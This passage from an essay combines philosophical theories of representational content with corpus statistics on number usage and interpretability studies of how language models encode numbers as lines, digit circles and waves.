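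If content depends on training history, later training might change what the number vectors represent without changing the vectors. Two models with identical vectors and processing could also have different contents because their training differed. These consequences are odd, and Shea faces a similar objection about "swampman", an imaginary exact copy of a person that forms by chance and has no history.

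Shea also holds that deliberate design can give a system a task. So a company that builds a calculator from a pretrained model might give the model the task of adding correctly, even without training it further. Williams would probably resist this, because Williams looked for tasks that don't depend on how people choose to interpret the model.

### The function that a model computes

The philosopher Frances Egan's function-theoretic account identifies the essential content of a computational mechanism with the mathematical function it computes, and doesn't rely on resemblance or training history. If part of a model maps 7 and 8 to 15, and in general maps a and b to a + b, it computes addition. Researchers may add that the model is working out prices or dates, but Egan treats such descriptions as a gloss that relates the computation to what the researchers want to explain.

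Egan's account gives mathematical content to any computation, so having such content doesn't show that a model has learned the structure of arithmetic rather than the statistics of text. A model that only estimated word frequencies would also compute a mathematical function, from pieces of text to probabilities. We still have to find out which function each part of a model computes. For example, a model that counts months by moving round a circle and one that uses ordinary addition give the same answers, but their steps compute different functions.

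### One vector with several contents

A vector may represent different things in different uses. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the signal that makes the animal move forward also switches off a reflex that would otherwise resist the movement. Shea holds that this signal has two contents because two systems use it differently. Similarly, one part of a language model might use the vector for 49 to do sums, while another uses it to predict whether 49 is a likely price.

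Content may also differ between layers. Shea discusses a small neural network called ALCOVE, which sorts objects into categories. Its first layer represents features such as size and brightness, its middle layer represents individual objects, and its last layer represents categories. A language model working out 47 + 36 might likewise represent numerals in early layers, numbers in the middle, and the probability of the next token at the end. The middle layers could then represent arithmetic structure even in a model whose only task is to predict text. This would be right only if addition is a better explanation of what those layers contribute than the way numerals are used in text.

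A layered account like this makes separate claims that researchers can check. Saying that every number vector represents "arithmetic or usage" would be less informative, because almost any result would fit one or the other. Shea points out that, given any signal, "A or B" is at least as probable as A. A stronger correlation with "arithmetic or usage" is therefore no reason to accept it as the content.

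We can extend Shea's reasoning about dots and tones to the described quantities. If a model uses the same number vectors for ages, prices and distances, and other vectors to distinguish these quantities, the number vectors probably represent numbers. The months are different because their uses have a common subject, the time of year, on which skiing, harvests and school terms all depend. If a model's task is to give a true answer, and it uses the months circle to work out whether Oslo is likely to have snow in January, the circle represents part of the yearly cycle.

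Some uncertainty about content may be impossible to remove. Shea accepts that the frog's cell could equally well represent flies or flying nutritious objects. Similarly, a number vector might represent either the number 7 or the property of having seven members. These two readings differ much less than arithmetic and usage do, since arithmetic and usage can require different answers to the same question.

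### Format and content

Charles Babbage's difference engine, a mechanical calculator designed in the nineteenth century, stores each decimal digit as the position of a wheel that returns to 0 after 9. Shea describes the engine's parts as representing numbers, although its wheels work in base ten. A circle of period 10 in a language model could have the same role, in which case base ten would be a feature of the vehicle and the content would still be arithmetical.

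Base ten would be part of the content if the model's success depended on it. "What is the last digit of 47?" is a question about a numeral, and its answer would change in another base. But if a model used the same circles to add "47", "forty-seven" and "XLVII", that would suggest the circles are only its way of storing numbers.

Uneven spacing can also be a feature of the vehicle. A British atlas may give Wales several pages and Mongolia only one because its readers visit Wales more often. Their travel habits explain the difference in scale, but the atlas doesn't represent those habits. Similarly, a model might put small numbers further apart because it has to distinguish them more often. The spacing would then be explained by how often people use each number, but it wouldn't represent how often they do.

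The same intervals between vehicles can correspond to distances on many scales. Shea allows the match to be approximate and chooses the scale that best explains the system's success. A compressed number line can therefore represent evenly spaced numbers, especially if later layers correct for the compression. If the model instead used the spacing to estimate how often people write each number, the spacing would represent frequency.

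The activity of the number sense can take many more values than there are whole numbers. Shea suggests that several values may represent the same whole number, or that each may represent a slightly different magnitude. In a language model, a point between the vectors for 7 and 8 could likewise represent 7.5, an uncertain 7, or nothing at all, depending on how later layers respond to it.

The table below shows what content each theory assigns to the vectors in particular uses. Where a theory does not determine the content, the table shows what the content depends on.

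| What the model uses | What counts as success | Theory | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern that someone can reason with | Reliable conclusions | Swoyer | The structure that the conclusions are about |
| A circle of twelve | Makes no difference to content | Cummins | Every cycle of twelve |
| Distances between number vectors | Suitable behaviour | O'Brien and Opie | Arithmetic structure or the numeral system, depending on what the behaviour is directed at |
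| A correspondence that helps more when it is closer | True answers or probable tokens | Gładziejewski and Miłkowski | The structure whose closer match increases success |
| Spacing that follows word frequency | Probable tokens | Shea; Williams | Usage statistics |
| Relations that add numbers, as a step towards a token | Probable tokens | Shea; Williams | Arithmetic structure at that step, if addition explains success better than usage |
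| Relations that add numbers | True sums | Shea | Arithmetic structure, if mathematical relations can explain success |
| The order of positions on a circle of period 10 | Correct answers about last digits | Shea | The numeral system |
| The months circle | True answers about seasons | Shea; Williams | Described quantities |
| Separately memorised sums | True sums or probable tokens | Shea | Nothing, as far as the geometry is concerned |
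| A part that computes a + b | Makes no difference to content | Egan | Addition |

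## Corpus studies of how numbers are used in text

Linguists and psychologists who have counted numbers in large collections of text, called corpora, agree that people use small numbers more often than large ones, and round numbers more often than their neighbours. Their counts differ in how steeply frequency falls as numbers get larger, which affects the spacing we should expect between a model's number vectors if usage shapes them.

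### Small numbers and large ones

Dehaene and Mehler compared number words in seven languages, but their corpus of American English had only a little over a million words. Jansen and Pollmann later counted the numbers from 2 to 1,000 in 40 million words of *The Times* from 1994. Coupland (2011) counted number words up to twenty in the British National Corpus, which holds 100 million words of British speech and writing. Coupland also counted both words and numerals up to 100 on the web. Both later studies confirmed Dehaene and Mehler's finding that frequency falls as numbers get larger, with peaks at round numbers.

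Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, found 1.74 million numbers in the British National Corpus. Their software combined adjacent number words, so "twenty five" counted once as 25, and excluded "one" when it was a pronoun. Of the whole numbers, 18.1% were 1, 10.8% were 2 and 5.9% were 3. Zero ranked 57th in frequency, perhaps because people rarely count with it. In arithmetic 0 comes just before 1, but ordering numbers by frequency would put it after dozens of larger numbers.

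If the frequency of a number n in text follows the formula f(n) = c/n^s, a larger exponent s means that frequency falls more steeply as n increases. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) counted 6,046,515 mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found an exponent of 0.773. *The compositional nature of number concepts* gives a much higher exponent for number words in Google Books. Woodin and colleagues' statistical model implies an exponent between these two, after allowing for roundness.

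| Count | Numbers | Text | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The compositional nature of number concepts* | 1 to 99 | Books | 2.05 | About 113 times rarer |
| Woodin and colleagues | 1 to 1,000,000 | British speech and writing | 1.57 | About 37 times rarer |
| Cacioli | 1 to 1,000 | Web pages | 0.77 | About 6 times rarer |

The studies differ in range, text and method, so it is hard to say which difference explains the gap. Whether numbers are written as words or numerals may also matter. Woodin and colleagues found that writers use words for about two-thirds of mentions of the numbers 1 to 9, but numerals for 93% of mentions from 10 to 999,999. A count of numerals alone would miss many mentions of small numbers, so frequency would seem to fall less steeply as numbers get larger. The split between words and numerals also affects language models, which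 have separate tokens for "7" and "seven".

How often a number appears also depends on the kind of text. The numbers 1 to 9 make up 78% of the numbers in fiction but only 44% in factual writing. The training text of different models can therefore have quite different usage statistics.

Cacioli uses the exponent to test an idea from neuroscience called efficient coding, on which a system with limited capacity devotes more of it to common values. In a simple version, the gap between each number and the next is proportional to how often people use the number. Adding up these gaps gives the position of n on the line:

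$$x(n) \propto \int_1^n t^{-s}\,dt = \frac{n^{1-s}-1}{1-s},$$

or the logarithm of n if s is exactly 1. On a logarithmic line, 100 is as far from 10 as 1,000 is from 100. With Cacioli's exponent, the second distance is about 1.7 times the first. With the exponent from Google Books, it is only about one eleventh of the first, so large numbers crowd together far more than on a logarithmic line. Cacioli argues that any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 gives roughly logarithmic spacing. The web count falls in this range but the book count doesn't, so a prediction of logarithmic spacing from usage depends on which text a model learned from.

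### First digits

Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right).$$

By this formula, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and only 4.6% begin with 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found a close match in the digits of Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of text for training the open Olmo models. Cacioli counted first digits in OpenWebText and found that their frequencies were within one or two percentage points of the formula.

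Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in a number, can arise from the quantities that people write about. If these quantities are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, 30.1% of them begin with 1, because the intervals from 1 to 2, from 10 to 20, and so on cover 30.1% of the scale. In base eight, a third of the same quantities would begin with 1, because the distance from 1 to 2 on the scale is a third of the distance from 1 to 8. A model that favours small digits in its answers might therefore reflect either the frequency of digits or the spread of the quantities.

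Benford's law doesn't follow from Cacioli's exponent of 0.773 alone. It would follow from an exponent of 1, whereas a smooth curve with an exponent of 0.773 would make 1 the first digit in only about 26% of mentions of numbers up to 999. Peaks at numbers such as 10 and 100 may make up some of the difference.

### Round numbers

In the British National Corpus, 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. Larger round numbers are even more common relative to their neighbours. While 100 is about 17 times as common as 99, 1,000 is 38 times as common as 999, and a million is 368 times as common as 999,999. The ratio for 1,000 would probably be higher if 999 weren't Britain's emergency phone number.

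Jansen and Pollmann proposed properties that are stricter than divisibility. A number has 10-ness if it is a single digit times a power of ten, as 300 is. It has 2-ness if it is a single digit times twice a power of ten, as 60 (3 × 20) is. They defined 5-ness in the same way and added 2.5-ness for numbers such as 750 (3 × 250). Woodin and colleagues found that 10-ness raises a number's frequency most, followed by 2.5-ness, 5-ness and 2-ness.

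Multiples of ten are still more common without these properties. By the model's estimates, 810 should be about 12 times as common as a number of similar size that isn't a multiple of five, while 815 should be only about 6% more common. 700, which has 10-ness, and 810 therefore differ in how often they are used, although they have the same last digit and the same position on a circle of period 10.

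Some patterns look more arithmetical. *The compositional nature of number concepts* reports that 24 is more common than 26, and 36 more common than 34, in all six languages studied. The pair 24 and 36 uses the same words for twenty, thirty, four and six as the pair 26 and 34, so those words alone can't explain the difference. The proposed explanation is that people mentally build numbers by adding and multiplying smaller ones, which makes 24 simpler than 26, which is 2 × 13. A mathematical model with three adjustable parameters accounts for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of frequency, but it doesn't reproduce the peaks at multiples of ten.

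The number 24 may also be common because a day has 24 hours and some goods come in dozens. But divisibility by 2 and by 3 still raises frequency even without multiples of 5 and 12, so dozens and round numbers aren't the whole explanation. Divisibility by 7 makes no measurable difference.

### Periods from counting alone

A preference for round numbers is enough to produce Fourier spikes. Suppose people write each multiple of ten from 0 to 90 exactly 60 times, and each remaining number below 100 10 times. Then the list of counts is 10 throughout, with an extra 50 at every tenth place.

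We can apply the discrete Fourier transform to this list, using the frequency of each number in place of its vector and taking periods T that fit a whole number of times into 100. The constant 10 contributes nothing at these periods, because its terms cancel. This leaves the ten multiples of ten, which we can write as 10m:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} \sum_{m=0}^{9} 50\, e^{-2\pi i\,(10m)/T}.$$

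If 10/T is a whole number, every exponential equals 1 and F(T) is 50. This happens at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. Periods shorter than 2 add nothing new because they give whole numbers the same positions as longer periods, apart from direction.

At any other period, the terms cancel. For example, ten steps round a circle of period 4 make two and a half turns, so the numbers 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 lie at 0°, while 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 lie at 180°. The five terms at 0° cancel the five at 180°.

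The list therefore has five equal spikes, even though it comes only from counting mentions. In general, if there are N numbers and people write each multiple of ten b extra times, each spike has height b√N/10.

Other habits change the heights of the spikes. If people also write 5, 15, 25 and so on an extra 20 times each, the spikes at periods 5 and 2.5 rise to 70, while those at 10, 10/3 and 2 fall to 30. But any list that depends only on the last digit has spikes at some or all of the same five periods, so the periods alone don't show whether the spikes come from a preference for round numbers or from a record of last digits.

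These spikes also don't imply that a model will arrange the last digits in a circle. In the example, 3 and 7 have the same frequency, so a model that stored only frequency would put them at the same point. Placing all ten digits at separate points on a circle requires more information, which could come from the digits themselves or from which numbers occur together.

### Years and clock times

Larger numbers usually appear less often in text, but years are an exception. In the British National Corpus, numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 are unusually common, and many of them become more common as they approach 1994, when the compilers finished collecting text. After allowing for size and roundness, Woodin and colleagues found that the ten most over-represented numbers were the years from 1984 to 1993. A model that mirrored these frequencies should treat years that were recent when its training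 text was collected as special, even though the calendar does not distinguish them from other years.

Other peaks come from particular documents. Numbers between about 36,000 and 40,000 are common in the same corpus because it includes political and economic records that often cite page numbers in that range. Another over-represented number, 80486, is the name of a microprocessor. A model trained on different text might not treat these numbers as special.

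Which times count as round depends on how the hour is divided. *The Preference for Approximation* (Solt, Cummins and Palmović, 2017) describes experiments in which Van der Henst and colleagues asked strangers the time. Multiples of five minutes were given by 98% of people with analogue watches and 66% of those with digital watches, compared with about 20% expected without rounding. People rounded less often when the questioner said he was setting his watch or had a meeting within minutes.

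By Jansen and Pollmann's criteria, 40 is rounder than 45. But on a clock, 45 minutes is three-quarters of an hour, while 40 minutes falls only on the finer scale of five-minute steps. Solt and colleagues tested how well people remembered train times and worked with clock times. Rounded times were easier in both tasks, and the clock's divisions also affected performance.

These experiments concern speech and memory, so they don't show how often particular times appear in text. Woodin and colleagues left out times such as "06:00" and ambiguous phrases such as "twelve fifty". Their count of numbers also doesn't cover the names of weekdays or months, so it doesn't show which hours or days writers mention most. The peaks at 12 and 15 in Dehaene and Mehler's count could come from hours and quarter-hours, but also from dozens and multiples of five.

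### Where the habits come from

People often use round numbers as approximations. A lecturer may say that 100 people came when the number was 97, but is unlikely to say 97 when it was 100. Rounding works better for quantities than for positions in a sequence, since someone can round the size of a crowd but not a page reference.

Notation affects which numbers count as round. In base ten, 100 has a short name and is the first three-digit number, and both would be true of 64 in base eight. People may use base ten because they have ten fingers. *The compositional nature of number concepts* reports very similar frequency patterns across six languages, but all six use base-ten numerals, so the similarity can't separate the effects of notation from those of human thought.

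Much of the decline in how often numbers are used as they get larger may be due to the quantities people describe, since groups of three are easier to come across than groups of 27. But people also choose the units, and Coupland notes that they can keep the number small by saying "10 minutes" instead of "600 seconds". *The compositional nature of number concepts* criticizes explanations based on need for assuming, without explaining why, that the need for a number n falls as 1/n².

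Dehaene and Mehler preferred the psychological explanation that people use larger numbers less because they represent them less precisely. They accepted that sampling, notation and the environment had some effect, but thought these couldn't explain the whole pattern. The difference between fiction and factual writing suggests that psychology can't fully explain the pattern either, because people with the same kinds of minds write both. Woodin and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

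### What each candidate predicts

*Spatial structure in the cultural ecosystem of number* reports that smaller numbers tend to come before larger ones in phrases such as "19 dogs and 32 cats" and in algebraic expressions. A model could therefore learn something about the order of numbers from word order, without using how often each number appears. A count of which numbers occur together would not capture this pattern unless it also recorded which came first.

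The table sets out what we should expect if the vectors mirror each candidate structure, and where these predictions coincide or differ.

| Feature | Arithmetic structure | Numeral system | Usage statistics | Described quantities | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General order | Small to large | Short numerals to long, then by leading digit | Common to rare, or by place in phrases | Small amounts to large | Mostly coincide |
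| Place of 0 | Next to 1 | With other single digits | Far from 1 by frequency | No items, just below one | Usage differs |
| Spacing | Even for addition, logarithmic for multiplication | Jumps at 10, 100 and 1,000 | Compressed, by an amount that depends on the text | Depends on the quantity | Coincide if logarithmic |
| Periods | No special role for ten | 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 | The same five, with heights set by habits | Those of coins, packs, clocks and calendars | Numerals and usage coincide; arithmetic differs |
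| Round numbers: 700 and 810 | Neither is special | Same last digit | 700 stands out more | Depends on how things are grouped | Differ |
| Neighbours: 199 and 200 | Next to each other | Far apart by edit distance | Far apart by frequency | Close as amounts | Numerals and usage differ from the others |
| Minutes: 40 and 45 | Neither is special | 40 is rounder | 45 stands out if writers favour quarter-hours | 45 marks a quarter-hour | Numerals differ from clock use |
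| Years | Evenly spaced | Breaks at decades and centuries | Recent years stand out | Evenly spaced in time | Arithmetic and time coincide; usage differs |
| Months | Cycle of twelve, if treated as remainders | Numbered 1 to 12, with no return to 1 | Ring, if nearby months occur together | Ring of the seasons | Coincide, except for numerals |

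## Measurements of number geometry in trained models

Researchers can test some of these predictions by feeding numbers to a trained model and examining the resulting vectors. Their results appear to conflict. Different teams have concluded that models space numbers logarithmically, store numerical value linearly, keep a separate circle for each digit, or use waves of many periods. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods pick up different parts of the same vectors. Nearly all the results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, because outsiders can't inspect the vectors of the leading commercial models.

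### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two structures by the distances between the items in each. A researcher computes the distance between the model's vectors for every pair of numbers, works out the distance each hypothesis predicts for the same pair, and correlates the model's distances with each hypothesis's predictions. The method works even though the vectors can have thousands of dimensions and the hypothesis only one, because both give a single distance per pair.

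The table below does this for the numbers 1, 2, 10 and 20, with invented distances for the model. The last row gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs from closest to furthest apart.

| Pair | Distance in the model | Even spacing | Logarithmic spacing | Difference in number of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.95 | 9 | 1.00 | 1 |
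| 1 and 20 | 1.20 | 19 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 and 20 | 1.05 | 18 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rank correlation with the model | | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Logarithmic spacing fits best. The number of digits takes only two values here, but it still fits better than even spacing because larger numbers have longer numerals. A hypothesis based on how often numbers are used could fit as well as logarithmic spacing, since frequencies proportional to 1/n would predict exactly the distances in the logarithmic column.

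The six distances come from only four vectors, so they aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for a fit. The Mantel test accounts for this by randomly reassigning the numbers to the vectors many times and counting how often a shuffled assignment fits as well as the real one. It can show that a fit isn't due to chance, but it can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict nearly the same distances.

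### Logarithmic against linear spacing

Cacioli used this method in a preprint, registering the hypotheses and success criteria before collecting data. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli gave each model 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, placing each number in five sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity". Averaging over the sentences gave one vector per number in each layer, and so 325 pairwise distances per layer.

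Logarithmic spacing fit the distances better than even spacing in all 16 layers of the upper half of both models. At the best layers in Llama, differences in logarithm accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for plain differences. The rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for differences in logarithm and 0.51 to 0.69 for plain differences. Logarithmic spacing also fit better in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which Cacioli added after registration, but the fit was weaker than in the first two.

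The choice of numbers limits what this result shows. Cacioli tested 1 to 9, then 10, 15, the multiples of ten from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in 0. A circle of period 10 puts all 16 at the same point, so it could be prominent in the vectors and still barely affect these distances. The sample also has no pair like 99 and 100, for which frequency and size predict very different distances.

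Cacioli planned to test for repeating patterns only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law formulas all fitted badly, explaining less than 20% of the variation in most layers. That never happened, so Cacioli didn't run the test. A good fit to a line doesn't rule out circles, so the lack of evidence for them here means little. The preprint also gives 0.68 as both the lowest rank correlation and the lowest share of variation explained, which are different measures, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

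To separate magnitude from notation, Cacioli measured how much of the variation in distance was explained by the logarithm of the number and how much by its digit count. Log magnitude accounted for 55% to 63%, and digit count for 8% to 15%. This is good evidence that the line isn't just a record of numeral length. But digit count is a crude stand-in for the numeral system, since 20 and 90 have the same count. The analysis also doesn't test whether tens and units are encoded separately, which would require numbers with a wider variety of digits. Cacioli had planned to compare "47" with "forty-seven" as well, but left this for later work.

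### A control for frequency

Word frequency alone could produce the whole logarithmic pattern. A model might arrange all words from common to rare, and the number line would be one example of this. Cacioli tested this by matching each of the 26 numbers with a noun that the model considered about equally probable. The match was close, with a rank correlation of 0.89. If frequency alone arranged the vectors, the nouns should have formed a similar line.

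The distances between nouns had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency rank, but 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning. So the simplest version of the usage hypothesis, that the number line is a side effect of a general tendency to sort words by frequency, is wrong.

The control doesn't rule out explanations based on co-occurrence. A model that learns only from text has to learn what nouns mean from the words around them. If "dog" and "cat" are close because they appear in similar sentences, 20 and 30 may be close for the same reason. The nouns also differ greatly in subject, which could hide a small frequency effect that would be visible among numbers, which all share a subject. A more direct test would compare the distances between number vectors with differences in how often people use those numbers. Cacioli counted the integers in web text but doesn't report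 this comparison.

Cacioli also tested the models on durations from one second to one year and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, and logarithmic spacing again fit better than even spacing throughout the upper layers. But in another control, two expressions for the same amount in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had less similar vectors than two different amounts in the same unit. If the vectors represented the durations themselves, equal durations should have been close together. Some of the logarithmic pattern may come from the unit words, since durations given in hours are usually longer than those given in seconds.

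### How much compression

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, also found compression, but its strength varied by model and by method. They took numbers near powers of ten (1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on) and put each at the end of a short list of equations in which numbers equal themselves, such as "12=12". They reduced the vectors at the last equals sign to one dimension. In five of the six models, the numbers fell almost in order along the first principal component, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was only 0.41.

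The researchers measured the spacing by calculating how quickly the gaps between successive powers of ten grow. On their index, 10 means even spacing, 1 means logarithmic spacing, and a value below 1 means that large numbers crowd together even more. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares, which finds the line that best predicts the numbers' values.

| Model | Index on the first principal component | Index on the line fitted to values |
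|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Each figure comes from the layer where its method worked best, so the two columns often describe different layers. Mistral's second figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28 between runs. Even so, a method given the right answers can make a compressed line look much more evenly spaced. Judging by the first column, "logarithmic" is only a rough description. Mistral fits it well, but Pythia and GPT-2 compress large numbers considerably more.

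Numeral length could explain part of the order, since numbers in higher groups have more digits. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with strings of random letters of matching lengths. In every model, a single line captured less of the variation for letters (16% to 24%) than for numbers (31% to 60%). But in Pythia and Mistral the letter strings still fell largely in order, with correlations of 0.89, so the order of the number groups in those models is weak evidence of anything beyond length.

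They also asked two Llama models for people's birth years and the populations of cities and countries, and examined the vectors before the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fitted line put birth years in order with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for populations. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation for birth years was only 0.03. A birth year never changes and sources usually agree on it, while sources give different populations for the same city. How consistently people write about a quantity may therefore affect how clearly a model orders it.

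### Reading values and digits

Probes test how well a number can be read from a model's vectors, not how the numbers are spaced. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave models addition problems and used linear probes to read the input numbers from the vectors in different layers. They concluded that models encode value linearly. Cacioli takes this result as support for a linear scale, whereas Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, describe the probe as estimating the number's logarithm. If the probe does estimate the logarithm, "linearly" refers to how the probe works and doesn't imply that the numbers are evenly spaced.

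Kadlčík and colleagues reported that the estimates were also imprecise, as did Levy and Geva (2024) in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. A probe that gives 371 for 375 tracks value very well, but a model that added with such estimates would usually get the sum wrong. Levy and Geva therefore tried to recover each digit separately.

They fed the numbers from 1 to 2,000 to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, fitted probes on 1,800 of them and tested the probes on the other 200. For each digit d in base b, a probe looked for two directions in the vector that would place the number at

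$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{b},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{b}\right).$$

In base ten, for example, the probe for the tens digit should put 375 seven tenths of the way round a circle. The researchers repeated this for bases from 2 to 14, and for a single circle holding all 2,000 numbers. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the base-ten probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, the figure was below 20%. The probe for the single large circle got the number right less than 1% of the time.

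This result is some of the clearest evidence against a purely arithmetical reading of these vectors, because the natural numbers have no preferred base. Base five did better than most, which fits the same explanation, since a number's last digit in base ten determines its last digit in base five. The tokenizer can't be the whole cause, because although Mistral receives numerals one digit at a time, Llama receives 375 as a single token and must have learned its digits from how people use numerals.

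The base-ten code also appears when numbers are written as words. Levy and Geva applied the Llama probes, without refitting them, to the words from "zero" to "fifty" and recovered 68.6% of the numbers at the best layer. This shows that the code doesn't just record the characters in the text, but not that it is independent of base ten, because English number words are also organised in tens. Circles for digits also appear in Gemma, another model that receives one digit at a time. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that these circles become clearer in deeper layers and that linear probes perform poorly on three-digit sums.

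### Waves shared by many models

Kadlčík and colleagues recovered whole numbers from embeddings rather than from later layers. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. Because each number has only one embedding, a probe has no other examples of a held-out number to train on and must predict where it lies from the pattern of the other numbers.

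One study compared probes for four patterns in number embeddings: an evenly spaced line, a logarithmically spaced line, the number's binary digits, and a set of sine and cosine waves. Each round fitted the probe on most of the numbers and tested it on the rest. The wave probe did best and identified almost every number in most models. For Llama 3 1B, it failed only on 0, 4, 977 and 999. It scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so it isn't so flexible that it would find a pattern in any data.

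OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, but it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A model can therefore add accurately without clear waves in its embeddings, though it may build a similar pattern in later layers.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) then compared eight models from these families. Distances between number embeddings agreed more closely across models than distances between random word pieces. The models also shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose 63 as the highest cut-off at which agreement was perfect, but random word pieces showed much less agreement at the same cut-off.

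Such agreement between models doesn't favour arithmetic over the other candidate explanations. Arithmetic is the same for every model, but these models also share the tokens from 0 to 999 and were trained on largely English text. Štefánik and colleagues point out that Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands rather than thousands. A model trained mostly on one of those languages would be a better test, because the numeral system and usage would change while arithmetic stayed the same.

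They also tested numbers inside ordinary sentences about times, medicine, cooking and calculation. Their probes usually recovered more than 90% of the numbers, and a probe fitted to one middle layer generally worked on others. But in Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to artificial arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text, while probes fitted to ordinary text worked on both. Results from isolated numerals and short equations may therefore not apply to ordinary text.

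The same kind of probe identified 11 of the 12 months in each of six models. It always missed the first month in the list, even with the list reversed, which suggests a fault in the probe. Finding a missing month from the other eleven requires the months to form a regular ring, which both the calendar and the statistics of month names predict.

### Numbers as strings

Marjieh and colleagues measured similarity by asking. They had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the ratings with edit distance and with a numerical distance that, apart from a tiny correction for zero, is

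$$d(x,y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|} = 1 - \frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}.$$

By this measure, 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart, while 199 and 200 are only 0.005 apart. Edit distance gives the opposite order.

On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Either measure can therefore explain about 9% of the variation, while only numerical distance explains another 52% or so and only edit distance explains about 12%. Replacing numerical distance with the plain difference between the numbers reduced the combined figure to 57%.

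The balance changed with the prompt. When Marjieh and colleagues labelled the numbers as strings, the programming term for text, the share explained by edit distance alone rose to 31% and the share for numerical distance fell to 41%. Writing the numbers in base four changed the balance even more. For Llama-3.1-70B, numerical distance explained 78% of the variation in base ten but only 34% in base four, while edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. The numbers were the same, so a model that compared them independently of notation should have given the same ratings. The models may just be bad at reading base four, but that would also mean their judgments of size depend on familiar numerals.

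A model could produce these ratings without having a matching internal geometry, so for Llama-3.1-8B the researchers also fitted linear probes to the vector at the end of the prompt. Predictions from the probe for numerical distance had a correlation of 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Predictions from the probe for edit distance had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. Some overlap is expected because the two distances are themselves correlated, but both kinds of similarity could be decoded from the same vector.

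### Different tasks

A number's vector also depends on the sentence around it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, and properties such as being odd or prime. They used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics.

For each pair of tasks, they moved, rotated and rescaled one set of nine points to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. The mismatch averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 after they shuffled the numbers. So the nine numbers kept nearly the same arrangement from task to task, but the arrangements mostly lay in different directions of the space. In the mathematical model, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. Digits and number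 words also occupied separate regions with similar layouts.

This explains how a probe can fail in a new context even when the relations between the numbers remain. It is less informative about which structure those relations mirror, because several candidates predict much the same order from 1 to 9, where larger numbers are generally rarer and no numeral has a second digit.

In the mathematical model, the direction separating odd from even numbers was at 88.8° to the direction of size, almost a right angle. The direction separating prime from composite numbers was at 68.8° to it. These results look arithmetical, since being prime doesn't depend on notation, but the separation may come partly from the prompt. One test sentence reads "The set of odd numbers includes three", and the vector for "three" could carry information from the earlier word "odd".

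### How the findings fit together

A logarithmic line, linear readability and digit circles can coexist in the same vectors. Suppose a model combines a logarithmic line, on which every tenfold increase takes 10 units, with a circle of period 10 and radius 2. The numbers 47 and 48 are only about 0.09 units apart on the line but 1.24 apart across the circle. The numbers 1 and 1,000 are 30 units apart on the line, while no two points on the circle are more than 4 apart.

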